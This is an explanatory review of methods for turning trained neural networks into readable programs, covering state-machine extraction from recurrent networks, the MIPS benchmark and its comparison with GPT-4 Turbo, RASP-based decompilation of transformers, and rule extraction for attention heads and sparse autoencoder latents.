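Researchers have been extracting finite state machines from recurrent networks since the early 1990s. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) credits Giles and colleagues with the first method, which clustered hidden states in much the same way as MIPS. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes the usual procedure, which is to cluster the hidden states, record the transitions each input causes between clusters, and then merge states that behave identically on all further input to get the smallest equivalent machine.

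MIPS has no step for merging equivalent states, so its program for bitwise AND keeps two bits of state when one would be enough. Three of the program's four states produce the same outputs whatever inputs follow. The network for this task probably has three distinct hidden values, like the network for OR, and MIPS may have split one of them because it needs the number of values to be a power of two.

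Clustering requires deciding how finely to divide the space of hidden states. Omlin and Giles's 1996 method cuts each dimension into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per dimension, a hidden state with 50 dimensions gives 2⁵⁰ boxes. A standard clustering algorithm such as k-means avoids creating so many boxes, but someone has to choose the number of clusters, and too few will merge states that behave differently.

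Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a way to avoid fixing this choice in advance. They used L\*, an algorithm from 1987 that reconstructs a finite state machine by asking two kinds of question. It can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string, and it can propose a complete machine and ask for a string on which the proposal is wrong. Running the network answers the first kind of question. An exact answer to the second is probably infeasible, so they approximated it:

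1. Divide the hidden states into a few regions, and treat each region as one state of a rough machine.
2. Compare the rough machine with the one L\* proposes until they disagree about a string.
3. Run the network on that string. If the proposal was wrong, give the string to L\* as a counterexample. If the rough machine was wrong, divide one of its regions.
4. Repeat until the two machines agree or the time runs out.

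Agreement doesn't prove that the machines match the network, but every counterexample shows a real mismatch. For networks trained on random machines with 10 states and three input symbols, the extracted machines agreed with the networks on at least 99.8 percent of test strings, even for strings of 1,000 symbols. On the same networks, the method of Omlin and Giles often produced over 60,000 states and hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

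The counterexamples also revealed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and was right on all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the procedure found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Another network had learned to check whether parentheses were balanced and was right on all of its roughly 44,600 training strings, but the procedure found an unbalanced string that it accepted.

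MIPS has no comparable search for errors. It starts from networks that pass a test on random examples, and Michaud and colleagues count a task as solved if the program gives the correct answers. If a network made a rare mistake like the one with "25.net", a simple formula could easily leave it out, and that omission would matter to anyone who kept using the network.

MIPS adds formulas to these methods. Weiss and colleagues noticed that each counterexample for the parentheses network extended the machine built by L\* by exactly one level of nesting, and the extracted machine handled at most eight levels. A finite state machine needs a separate state for every level, and its table doesn't show that all levels follow the same rule. A program with whole-number variables can cover every level by adding 1 for an opening parenthesis and subtracting 1 for a closing one. *Passive Learning of Lattice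 Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends the extraction of state machines to very large or infinite sets of inputs, but it still produces a machine with states and transitions.

A formula also covers states that nobody has observed, where it can be wrong about the network. The rule for parentheses has no upper limit, but a real network's counter might stop at some depth, like the one that stopped at 15 in the odd-or-even task. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about the state machines it extracts. Its proofs of equivalence apply to those machines, but to the original networks only under additional conditions.

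## Which tasks did MIPS solve, and why did it fail on the rest?

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks. Each task turns one or two lists of 10 or 20 bits or whole numbers into a new list. They wrote the tasks by hand and kept at most six from any group of similar ones. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest language model in January 2024. A task counted as solved only if the result was a Python program with 100 percent accuracy.

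MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. Both solved 19 of the same tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11. Neither solved the remaining 19. In the table, a running total modulo 3 means the remainder when the total so far is divided by 3.

| Kind of task | Tasks | MIPS | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, or sum of the last 2 to 7 numbers | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Current item or an earlier one | 7 | 7 | 7 |
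| Bitwise XOR, OR, AND and NOT | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Odd-or-even tasks on bits | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Differences, absolute values and equality | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Position of a particle under a force | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Binary addition | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Addition in bases 3 to 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Running total modulo 3 to 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum, maximum and most common number | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Binary division by 3, 5 and 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
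| Others, such as palindromes and perfect squares | 8 | 0 | 4 |

### Many of the successes are weighted sums

For 23 of the 62 tasks, the network that MIPS trained was entirely affine, with no ReLU in either f or g. MIPS solved 21 of these tasks but only 11 of the other 39.

The output of an affine recurrent network is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, plus a number that doesn't depend on them. For example, one task gives the forces on a free particle and asks for its position, which after three steps is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃. Ordinary linear regression could find these weights from the inputs and outputs without examining the network, though for OR and AND one would also have to round the result. About two thirds of the successes are therefore weak evidence that MIPS can recover an algorithm from a network's internals. The other 11, which include binary addition, XOR, absolute values and the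 running total modulo 3, are better evidence.

The journal version of *Opening the AI Black Box* lists which part of MIPS was responsible for each task. Linear regression solved 17 of its 18 tasks and the method for bits solved 10 of 15, but the brute-force formula search solved only 5 of 27. One of those five, the current number minus the previous one, is itself linear. Michaud and colleagues did not expect MIPS to solve the remaining two tasks, recognising palindromes and reducing a row of grey pixels to black and white.

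### Why the other tasks failed

Michaud and colleagues describe two main ways in which MIPS fails. One is noise and nonlinearity in the hidden states, as in the task |current number| − |previous number|. The hidden states nearly form a lattice, but the integer autoencoder assigns the wrong whole number to a few of them. The formula search then fails, because it accepts only a formula that matches all 100 rows it checks. If 5 percent of the rows were wrong, the correct formula would match 100 random rows less than 1 percent of the time. A person could still recognise the formula from such a table. Michaud and colleagues suggest learning the formula from examples with a smaller range of numbers.

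The other problem is that some networks use continuous variables. Michaud and colleagues give this as the reason MIPS failed on the three majority tasks, which ask for the most common number so far. A person would keep a count of each number, and counts form a lattice. But a network could instead track the share of ones among the digits so far. Over ten digits, that share could be 1/2, 1/3, 2/7 and so on, and the widest lattice spacing that fits all of these fractions is 1/2520. The variable would then look like an integer with thousands of possible values, and the formula search would have little chance of finding a rule. Michaud and colleagues think adding floating-point variables to MIPS would probably help.

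These examples cover only 4 of the 30 failures. Michaud and colleagues give no specific reason for most of the rest, although they say that many failed "only just barely". Their description of the method suggests some likely causes.

Addition in base 3 needs the formula (carry + s + t) % 3 for the output digit. This takes seven symbols in reverse Polish notation, and the search stops at six. The formulas for bases 4 to 7 are also seven symbols long. Noise is unlikely to have caused the failures in bases 3 to 5, where the networks had only two hidden numbers and a loss of zero.

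The network that finds the smallest number so far was just as clean, with a single hidden number. But MIPS failed on this task because its search has no "minimum" operation, and no division with which to compute the minimum as (a + b − |a − b|)/2. Michaud and colleagues had included tasks with minimum, maximum, majority and absolute values because they expected ReLU networks to learn them easily. The networks did learn them, but MIPS produced correct code for only two of these tasks, both involving absolute values.

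MIPS solved the task of checking whether the last three bits contain an odd number of ones, but it failed on the same task with four bits. A network for four bits has to store the three most recent bits and its current answer, which makes 16 states. MIPS would have to try 16! (about 21 trillion) ways of labelling them. For three bits, there are eight states and only 40,320 ways to label them.

MIPS's failure on running totals modulo 4 to 8 is harder to explain, because a formula such as (a + b) % 5 is as short as (a + b) % 3, which MIPS did find. One possible cause is the shape of the hidden states. Liao (2024), one of the developers of MIPS, notes in the thesis *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that networks trained on modular addition tend to arrange numbers in a circle. Five states at the corners of a regular pentagon can't all belong to one lattice, so the integer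 autoencoder would fail. The network for modulo 3 had only one hidden number, so its states had to lie on a line. However, Michaud and colleagues do not mention circles as a cause.

It is puzzling that MIPS failed on the task of outputting whether the number of bits so far is odd. The bits' values don't matter, so the answer alternates between 1 and 0, and one line of code would be enough. The network had one hidden number, no ReLU and a loss of zero.

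Network size may also matter. Every network MIPS solved had at most seven hidden numbers, and MIPS failed on all five larger networks, which had between 18 and 81. But a large network doesn't always mean a hard task. The network for totals modulo 8 had 67 hidden numbers while the one for modulo 7 had 4, so the search for a small network probably missed a much smaller solution for modulo 8.

### How readable are the programs?

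The best programs are as clear as code a person would write. For example, the program for the odd-or-even task updates its state with one line, `next_a = a ^ b`, which is the bit flip from the earlier examples.

Others contain arbitrary constants. The running-total program counts down from 884, as described earlier. Even the program that returns the current number x first stores 99 − x, then outputs 99 minus the stored value. Simple algebra removes these annoying constants.

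The program for bitwise AND is correct but much too long. To update one of its two bits, it lists six cases with four conditions each, where a person would write `c and d`. Some of those conditions test the old state, which has no effect on the answer.

The earlier example, summing the last five numbers, shows how much simplifying the network's weights helps. In both programs below, x is the current input, and the other letters on the right of each rule stand for their values before the update.

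| | Without simplification | With simplification |
|---|---|---|
| New a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
| New d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | 483 − new d | Sum of the five new values |
| State after the inputs 3, 5, 2 | 190, 4, 5, 473, 5 | 2, 5, 3, 0, 0 |

Both programs output 10 after these inputs. In the simplified version, the state is the recent inputs in order, so the rule is obvious. In the other version, only d has a clear meaning (483 minus the answer), and a reader would need several lines of algebra to see why the program works.

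A short program can still use unexpected variables. One task asks for the position of a particle on a spring. A textbook solution keeps the position and the velocity. Without its constants, the program from MIPS instead keeps the current position p and the previous position q:

new p = p − q + x

new q = p

If the particle gets one push of strength 1 and no further force, its positions are 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then 1 again, so it oscillates as it should. The velocity is p − q, so the two positions can be calculated from one position and the velocity, and vice versa. The program therefore doesn't show which pair the network stores. Since this network is affine, the two descriptions differ only in their choice of coordinates.

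### What the proof of the adder covers

Michaud and colleagues give a formal proof for only one of the 32 programs, the binary adder. The proof covers ten-digit binary numbers and ignores the carry out of the last digit, so 1023 + 1 = 0 counts as correct.

To prove anything about the program's loop, Dafny needs a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true before every pass through the loop. It checks that the statement is true at the start, that each pass keeps it true, and that the final result follows from it. The main invariant for the adder expresses the carry in terms of the previous place alone. If s and t are the digits there and r is the output digit, then

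carry = (s or t) and not (r and s ≠ t)

When both digits are 1, there is always a carry, and when both are 0, there never is. When only one digit is 1, an output of 1 means that no carry came in, so none goes out, while an output of 0 means that a carry came in and made the total 2, so a carry goes out.

People wrote this invariant and the other annotations. Strictly speaking, the proof covers the Dafny translation, not the Python program. Michaud and colleagues say such work should ideally be fully automatic. At present, someone has to understand the adder well enough to state why it works before Dafny can verify it.

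### Is the benchmark a fair test?

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, but that rate is a poor guide to how often it would work on a new task. Michaud and colleagues discarded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, and they don't say how many there were. If there were 20, for example, the success rate for the whole process would fall from 52 to 39 percent. Discarding them is reasonable for testing only the conversion into code, but someone who wants a program needs both the training and the conversion to succeed. The rate also depends on the mix of tasks, because sums and recall of earlier items make up 14 of the 32 successes.

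The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo had to infer each task from ten-element lists taken from the training data, without a description in words. The study mentions two lists, but the prompt refers to a table with two lists in each row, so it isn't clear how many examples the model saw. It still saw far fewer than the networks, each of which trained on 41 or 82 million examples, counting repeats. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts at each task, and one correct program was enough to count the task as solved.

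GPT-4 Turbo's failures look partly random. It found the sum of the last four, five, six and seven numbers, but not of the last two or three. It also solved addition in base 6, but not in bases 2 to 5 or 7. If the researchers had run it again, it might therefore have solved some of the 13 tasks that only MIPS solved. It may also have been credited with tasks it didn't solve. The researchers prompted it to test its program on elements of the lists it had already seen, and if they used no other check, a program that was wrong in general could have passed.

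Michaud and colleagues say that their benchmark can never show that MIPS outperforms a language model, since many language models can write far more complicated programs. They wanted to know whether MIPS could solve some tasks that a language model could not. Lad (2024), another of the developers, describes MIPS in the thesis *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety* as "outperforming GPT-4 in 13 unique challenges". This is true of those 13 tasks, but the abstract doesn't mention the 11 that only GPT-4 Turbo solved. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with a current language model, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

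A more important limitation for interpretability is that MIPS trains its own network. It looks for the smallest one that can do the task, and Michaud and colleagues found that a small L1 penalty on the weights sometimes made the lattice easier to read. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether MIPS can explain a network trained by someone else for another purpose, which would usually be larger and less tidy. The success criterion doesn't directly test fidelity either, and the study reports no interventions to check whether the program's variables play the same role in the network.

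In the journal version, Michaud and colleagues say that they wanted a proof of principle that fully automatic conversion of learned algorithms into code is "not impossible", and that they did not set out to beat other methods of program synthesis. A few clear successes, such as the binary adder, are enough to support that modest claim.

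## Can programs be extracted from transformers?

MIPS can write its programs as loops because a recurrent network repeats the same step for every input. A transformer instead processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers, and its attention heads fetch information from other tokens. A program extracted from a transformer therefore needs basic operations that resemble attention.

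### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted state machines from recurrent networks, designed a language for this purpose in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). It is called RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, and each of its operations works on a whole sequence at once. This program reverses a string:

```
opposite = length - indices - 1
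flip = select(indices, opposite, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On the input "abc", the positions in `indices` are 0, 1 and 2, so `opposite` is 2, 1 and 0. The `select` operation compares every pair of positions and records the matches in a table of yes-or-no entries. Here, position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself, and position 2 selects position 0. The `aggregate` operation averages the values at the selected positions, or copies the value if there is only one, so the result is "cba".

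*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes how RASP corresponds to a transformer. A RASP sequence roughly corresponds to the residual stream, arithmetic at each position to an MLP layer, and `select` followed by `aggregate` to an attention head. The program above lets a position read later tokens, which a language model can't do. Work on language models therefore uses a causal version of RASP, in which each position can read only itself and earlier positions.

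When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on several tasks, the number of layers and heads that a task's RASP program needs helped predict how many the network needed. But according to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the attention of the network trained to reverse strings only partly matched the program's. A RASP program shows one way a transformer could do a task, but a trained transformer might do it differently.

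Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also succeed on longer ones, an ability called length generalization. If the conjecture holds because such networks run short programs, researchers should be able to find those programs in the weights.

Two projects from 2023 avoided having to interpret ordinary trained weights. Tracr compiles a RASP program into transformer weights. This gives researchers networks whose correct explanation they already know, and several teams have tried to recover the programs from such weights. But compiled weights mirror the program they came from, so success on them is weak evidence that a method can handle trained ones. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained a restricted kind of transformer that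 can be converted directly into code. Its attention heads must make discrete choices, and each module writes its result to a separate place instead of adding it to everything else. Zhang, Bi and colleagues point out in *Weights to Code* (2026) that the resulting programs handle only categories or values on a finite grid.

### An exact translation

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary trained transformer. They call their method decompilation, after the programs that turn machine instructions back into source code. The method first rewrites the entire network as a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, and then removes as much of the program as possible.

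D-RASP differs from RASP mainly in its `select` operation, which gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no. The `aggregate` operation turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average, as attention does. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token at that position and 0 for all others. `pos` encodes the position in the same way.

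In a network of the GPT-2 type, the residual stream begins as

E × token + P × pos

where E and P are tables of learned weights. Since each stream is a sum of two terms, an attention score between two positions is a sum of four: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each becomes one `select` line. The matrix for the first has a row and a column for every token, so a person can look up how strongly "then" attends to "if". The head's output likewise splits into an average of the attended tokens and an average of the attended positions. No variable here depends on the arbitrary coordinates of the stream.

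Layer normalization gets in the way. Before each attention or MLP layer, the network subtracts the average of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on everything in the stream, so the terms no longer separate. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed factor γ′ can replace the division:

(x − average) / (standard deviation) × γ + β → (x − average) × γ′ + β

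(The full formula also adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) Attribution graphs also hold this rescaling fixed, but they use its value for a single prompt, while γ′ has to work for every input. Huang and colleagues prove that if γ′ works exactly, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the network.

### Why the program is so long

Every attention head makes a new variable from each existing one, since it could be averaging any of them. With four heads, attention turns 2 variables into 10. Huang and colleagues then split the MLP layer into separate functions of each variable, which doubles the number to 20. In addition, each head needs a `select` line for every pair of existing variables. For a network with four layers and four heads per layer, their formula gives these numbers:

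| Layer | Variables before | `select` lines | Variables after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 20,000 |

With the remaining operations, the program has 16,201,616 lines. The program for a network with one layer and four heads has only 56. The number of lines grows exponentially with the network's depth but doesn't depend on its width.

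Huang and colleagues shorten the program in three stages:

1. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the predictions close to the network's. Constants replace whatever the gates remove. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they start with large groups of connections and expand only what survives.
2. They try to replace each MLP function with a simple one from a library, such as "keep only the largest entry".
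3. They try to replace each matrix with a standard one, such as "the key equals the query". If no standard matrix works, they look for one with few nonzero entries, all whole numbers.

A program is accepted if it agrees with the network on at least 90 percent of inputs, so the exact translation is only a starting point. This test is strict because the predictions for an input must agree at every position that counted in training. One wrong token in a copied list of 100 makes the whole input a mismatch. Still, agreement shows only that the remaining parts are enough to produce the behaviour, since the gates may have switched off another route through the network that also produces it.

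### What the programs look like

One task was to find the most frequent character in a string. For this task, the 56 lines and the 16 million lines both shrank to the same three, which amount to:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty list means every position gets equal weight, so `a1` holds each character's share. For "abb", the shares are 1/3 and 2/3, and the larger one gives the answer.

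Another network learned to copy a list without repeated items. Leaving out scale factors and some special handling of the markers for the start and end of the list, its program is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
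```

The first two lines store the previous token at each position. The next two find the position whose previous token matches the current one and fetch the token there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 14, the program finds the earlier 14 and fetches the 23 that followed it. Language models use the same mechanism, called an induction head, to continue "Aunt" with "Sally" when "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text. Line 3 shows why the head attends where it does, which the original attribution graphs left out. The program covers lists of every length.

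A third program checks nested brackets up to four levels deep, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. It uses the shares of "a", "b" and the start marker among the tokens so far. After the marker and "aab", these shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The difference between the shares of "a" and "b" equals the marker's share, so the current depth is 1. The network allows another "a" as long as the difference is less than four times the marker's share. The marker's share shrinks at the same rate as the others, so this comparison doesn't depend on length, unlike the one with a fixed cutoff in the bracket circuit of OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer.

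Some of these programs are less simple than their line counts suggest, because their matrices can be complicated. The program for sorting numbers gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, but no matrix in the library could express this pattern. The vocabulary has 150 numbers, so the matrix has more than 22,000 entries, and people have to recognise the pattern in a heat map. The next step, an MLP function, also had no match in the library.

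### When decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues trained small networks of up to four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets). The training inputs had at most 50 tokens, and the test inputs had up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that did best on long inputs.

This network still worked at the longest lengths on eight algorithmic tasks, and all eight could be decompiled. Decompilation failed on the other three: copying a string with repeated symbols, binary addition and the odd-or-even task. MIPS had solved the last two with recurrent networks. On the formal languages, 14 networks generalized to longer inputs, and 9 of these could be decompiled. None of the 3 that didn't generalize could be decompiled.

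Huang and colleagues see this as evidence that networks that generalize often run simple programs, and that the others probably have no short program to find. The successful decompilations support the first claim well. The second is less certain, partly because some of the failed networks hadn't learned their task. The one for addition was right on only 50 percent of inputs, even at the lengths it had trained on. Decompilation also failed for five networks that did generalize, each time because no fixed factor could replace layer normalization. One of these networks handled brackets up to three levels deep, although decompilation worked for two, four and twelve levels. A short program for three levels clearly exists, so either this network doesn't use it or the method can't express how it does.

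Some networks may be hard to decompile partly because they behave erratically on long inputs, which no short program would reproduce. To test this, the researchers took six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond it, and required the extracted program to match the network only up to that length. Three could now be decompiled, and three still couldn't, so good performance on familiar lengths doesn't guarantee a readable program. One copying network, saved shortly before the end of training, couldn't be decompiled even though it was right on 99.9 percent of short inputs and 81 percent of the longest. The fully trained version could be decompiled.

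Random starting weights also matter. The researchers trained ten networks with the same design for each of the eight tasks. On the task of finding the most frequent character, the ten networks had seven different patterns of surviving connections but all gave the same program, which suggests that the program captures something more general than one network's wiring. On the task of counting from one number to another, only one network in ten generalized, and only one could be decompiled. Networks that can be decompiled usually generalize, but not always. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, two of the ten networks with a smaller design could be decompiled, although none generalized.

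*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) gives a clearer example of why there is no single program for a task. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers and then removed the second attention layer. Depending on the starting weights, accuracy either stayed at 100 percent or fell to about zero. Only the networks that needed both layers could also sort much longer lists. Yet the networks that needed only one layer generalized better when the task was to find the smallest number. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, one-layer sorting networks did generalize, but those networks were trained on lists of many different lengths.

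The simpler sorting networks were perfect on random lists but couldn't sort a shuffled run of consecutive numbers, such as 7, 5, 8, 6. Such lists are very rare in a random sample, so an extracted program could match the network on nearly every test input without reproducing this failure.

### Training a transformer to be readable

Zhang and colleagues follow the approach of *Learning Transformer Programs* but allow ordinary numbers as variables. Their Discrete Transformer has several restrictions:

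- The residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Each module appends its result to the list, so nothing overlaps and superposition can't occur.
- Each attention head picks one earlier position and copies a number from it unchanged.
- Each MLP module reads only two numbers and computes one new number from them.
- The output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list.

Discrete choices have no gradient, so training begins with soft ones. A module first reads a weighted mixture of all the numbers in the list, and a "temperature" τ controls how evenly it mixes them. With an ordinary softmax, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of about 52 and 48 percent at τ = 10, but more than 99.99 percent and less than 0.01 percent at τ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues lower τ from 10 to 0.1 during training. They also use a modified softmax that adds random noise early on and can later give weights of exactly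 zero.

The method then derives code from each part in turn. It tests whether each attention head always attends a fixed number of steps back, or always to the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. For each MLP module, the symbolic regression program PySR searches for a formula. Finally, the method works back from the output to the input, dropping numbers with negligible weights and tracing the rest.

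One task is to output whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. If x is the current bit and p the previous one, the extracted code computes

v = 3.57 × (p − 0.41) × (x − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p

This is hard to read, but it multiplies out to x + p − 2xp, apart from rounding. When x and p are bits, the formula gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. A person would have written this as XOR, but the network learned an arithmetic expression that matches XOR on bits, and PySR searches for formulas of the same kind.

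Zhang and colleagues tested the Discrete Transformer on 24 tasks with whole-number outputs, mostly from the MIPS benchmark, leaving out those whose rules PySR couldn't express. The extracted programs were perfect on 20 tasks. MIPS was perfect on 21, including binary addition, where the Discrete Transformer's program reached 99 percent. The comparison is only approximate, because the results table lists MIPS as solving the tasks of finding the larger and the smaller of the last two numbers, yet MIPS solved none of the minimum and maximum tasks in its published benchmark. The Discrete Transformer has a clearer advantage on five tasks with continuous variables, such as a moving average and a damped spring, which MIPS can't handle. The typical error of the extracted programs on these tasks was below 0.01.

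The tasks are also easier in this form than they were for MIPS because, when a task requires memory, the transformer receives the earlier outputs as part of its input. In the odd-or-even task, the previous output shows whether the count was odd, so the network has to combine only two bits and needs no hidden state. Addition is harder because the carry never appears in the output, so the network has to compute it from the previous digits.

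The restrictions partly decide which program comes out. For the particle on a spring, the network normally finds the rule that MIPS found:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

When Zhang and colleagues hid the last two positions from it, it found

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

which follows from the first rule by substitution. Similarly, the network usually computes the larger of two numbers with a ReLU, but without MLP modules it used an attention head that picks the larger one. This is useful for someone who wants a particular form of a scientific law. It is less helpful for explaining an existing transformer, which had none of these restrictions when it learned the task.

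### Asking a language model to write the code

The third method of 2026 works on ordinary language models, but it translates only one part of them. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python functions that predict where an attention head looks. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models: BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. For each head, the procedure was:

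1. Run the model on simple children's stories and record how much attention each token pays to every other token.
2. Put the strongest 2.5 percent of these weights into a prompt, and ask Claude Sonnet 4 for a function that takes a sentence and returns the full table of weights.
3. Compare the function's table with the real one on other sentences.
4. Show the language model its best and worst cases, let it revise the function once, and keep the better version.

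The whole collection cost about $150. The language model guesses each rule from examples, much as it does when it labels a latent, but writing the rule as code makes it precise enough to run. Huang and colleagues' programs, by contrast, come from the weights.

The overlap score compares two tables of weights position by position and divides the sum of the smaller entries by the sum of the larger ones. For example, if a token attends to three others with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the function predicts 1, 0 and 0, the smaller entries add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2. The score is 0.67, although the function placed 80 percent of the attention correctly.

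The average scores are uncertain because the main text and the appendix disagree:

| Model | Best function, main text | Best function, appendix | Function written for that head, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3B | 0.79 | Not given | Not given |

Hayes and colleagues don't explain the difference. They conclude from the main text's figures that larger models have more specialised heads, which are easier to describe. This conclusion is doubtful, because in the appendix they describe the scores for Llama-3B as "generally moderate" and those for GPT-2 as high. BERT, whose tokens can also attend to later tokens, had the worst fit.

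The "best" function for a head is the one with the highest score in the whole collection. For 95.8 percent of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 percent in TinyLlama, a function written for another head scored higher than the one written for that head. In TinyLlama the improvement was large, from 0.28 to 0.67. The language model was therefore poor at describing the specific head it was given, and much of the success comes from searching a large library of general patterns.

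Many of these patterns are variations on "attend to the first token", which heads in language models often do when there is nothing useful to fetch. If a head puts 95 percent of its attention on the first token and 5 percent on earlier mentions of a name, a function that always chooses the first token would score 0.90 but miss the only interesting thing the head does. Hayes and colleagues note that many Llama-3B heads in the same broad category occasionally behave differently.

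### Do the attention programs work in place of the heads?

Replacing attention heads with the functions can show whether such omissions matter. Hayes and colleagues did this, starting with the highest-scoring heads, and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16 percent on average, which corresponds to a drop of about 14 percent in the probability of the correct token. The test texts were children's stories like those used to write the functions, so perplexity could rise more on ordinary text.

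How impressive this is depends on what happens without the functions. Hayes and colleagues tried two alternatives:

- **A function from the wrong category:** perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent after they had replaced only 5 to 10 percent of the heads.
- **Deleting the head's output:** this was worse than the functions at every level in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, it made no difference which of the two they used until about a quarter of the heads were gone.

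Deleting a head is a more important comparison than giving it the wrong attention pattern. A wrong pattern feeds misleading information to later layers, which is evidently much worse than feeding them nothing, so it is easy to beat. The TinyLlama result means that the first quarter of its replacements provide no evidence for the functions, because those heads contribute so little on this text that almost any harmless substitute would do. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the functions do seem to preserve something the models use.

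Hayes and colleagues also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions and found no significant loss with 30 to 40 percent of heads replaced. Their conclusion that the replacements capture almost completely what those heads do is too strong, because deleting the heads gave nearly the same results until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Each accuracy also comes from only 200 questions, so chance alone could shift it by several percentage points.

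An attention head computes which positions to attend to, then moves information from them. Even a perfect function would replace only the first step. The learned weights would still determine what the head reads at each position and what it adds to the residual stream. For example, a function may show that a verb attends to its subject, but not whether the head passes on the subject's number, its meaning or something else. The function doesn't replace the MLP layers either. D-RASP translates all of these parts, but so far only for small networks that perform a single task.

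### Rules over sparse autoencoder latents

SAE latents could help extract programs by labeling the inputs and outputs of attention heads. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried this on GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained a separate SAE on each head's output and used existing SAEs for the input. Then they looked for rules that predict when an output latent is active.

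The simplest rule is a skip-gram, such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". Under this rule, the output latent for "English" becomes active if the current word is "speaks" and a Canadian city appeared somewhere earlier. Such a rule has two scores, both computed from the weights. The attention score measures how strongly the latent for "speaks" makes the head attend to the latent for a Canadian city. The value score measures how much the city latent raises the output latent once the head attends to it. If both scores are positive, the two latents form a rule with the output latent.

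An SAE has far too many pairs of latents to check them all, so Friedman and colleagues took the 100 input latents with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 latents that attend to it most. They ranked these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their estimated effect on a small set of texts. They describe an output latent as a list of pairs joined by "or".

Some descriptions are very short, such as the pair "if … then", which explains most of the behaviour of one latent in the first layer. According to Friedman and colleagues, about 100 rules describe a majority of latents well, but latents in later layers need more rules, and those rules still fit them less well. A list of 100 rules for one latent is already long for a person to read. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish the 100 texts on which a latent was most active from 100 on which it was silent.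 They didn't have to predict weak or middling values.

The more original finding is that some rules stop a latent from becoming active. One latent responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address. But if "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and the latent becomes less active. Attention weights add up to 1, so a large weight on one token lowers the weights on all the others. If "://" had half of the attention and "twitter" then took half of the total, "://" would be left with a quarter.

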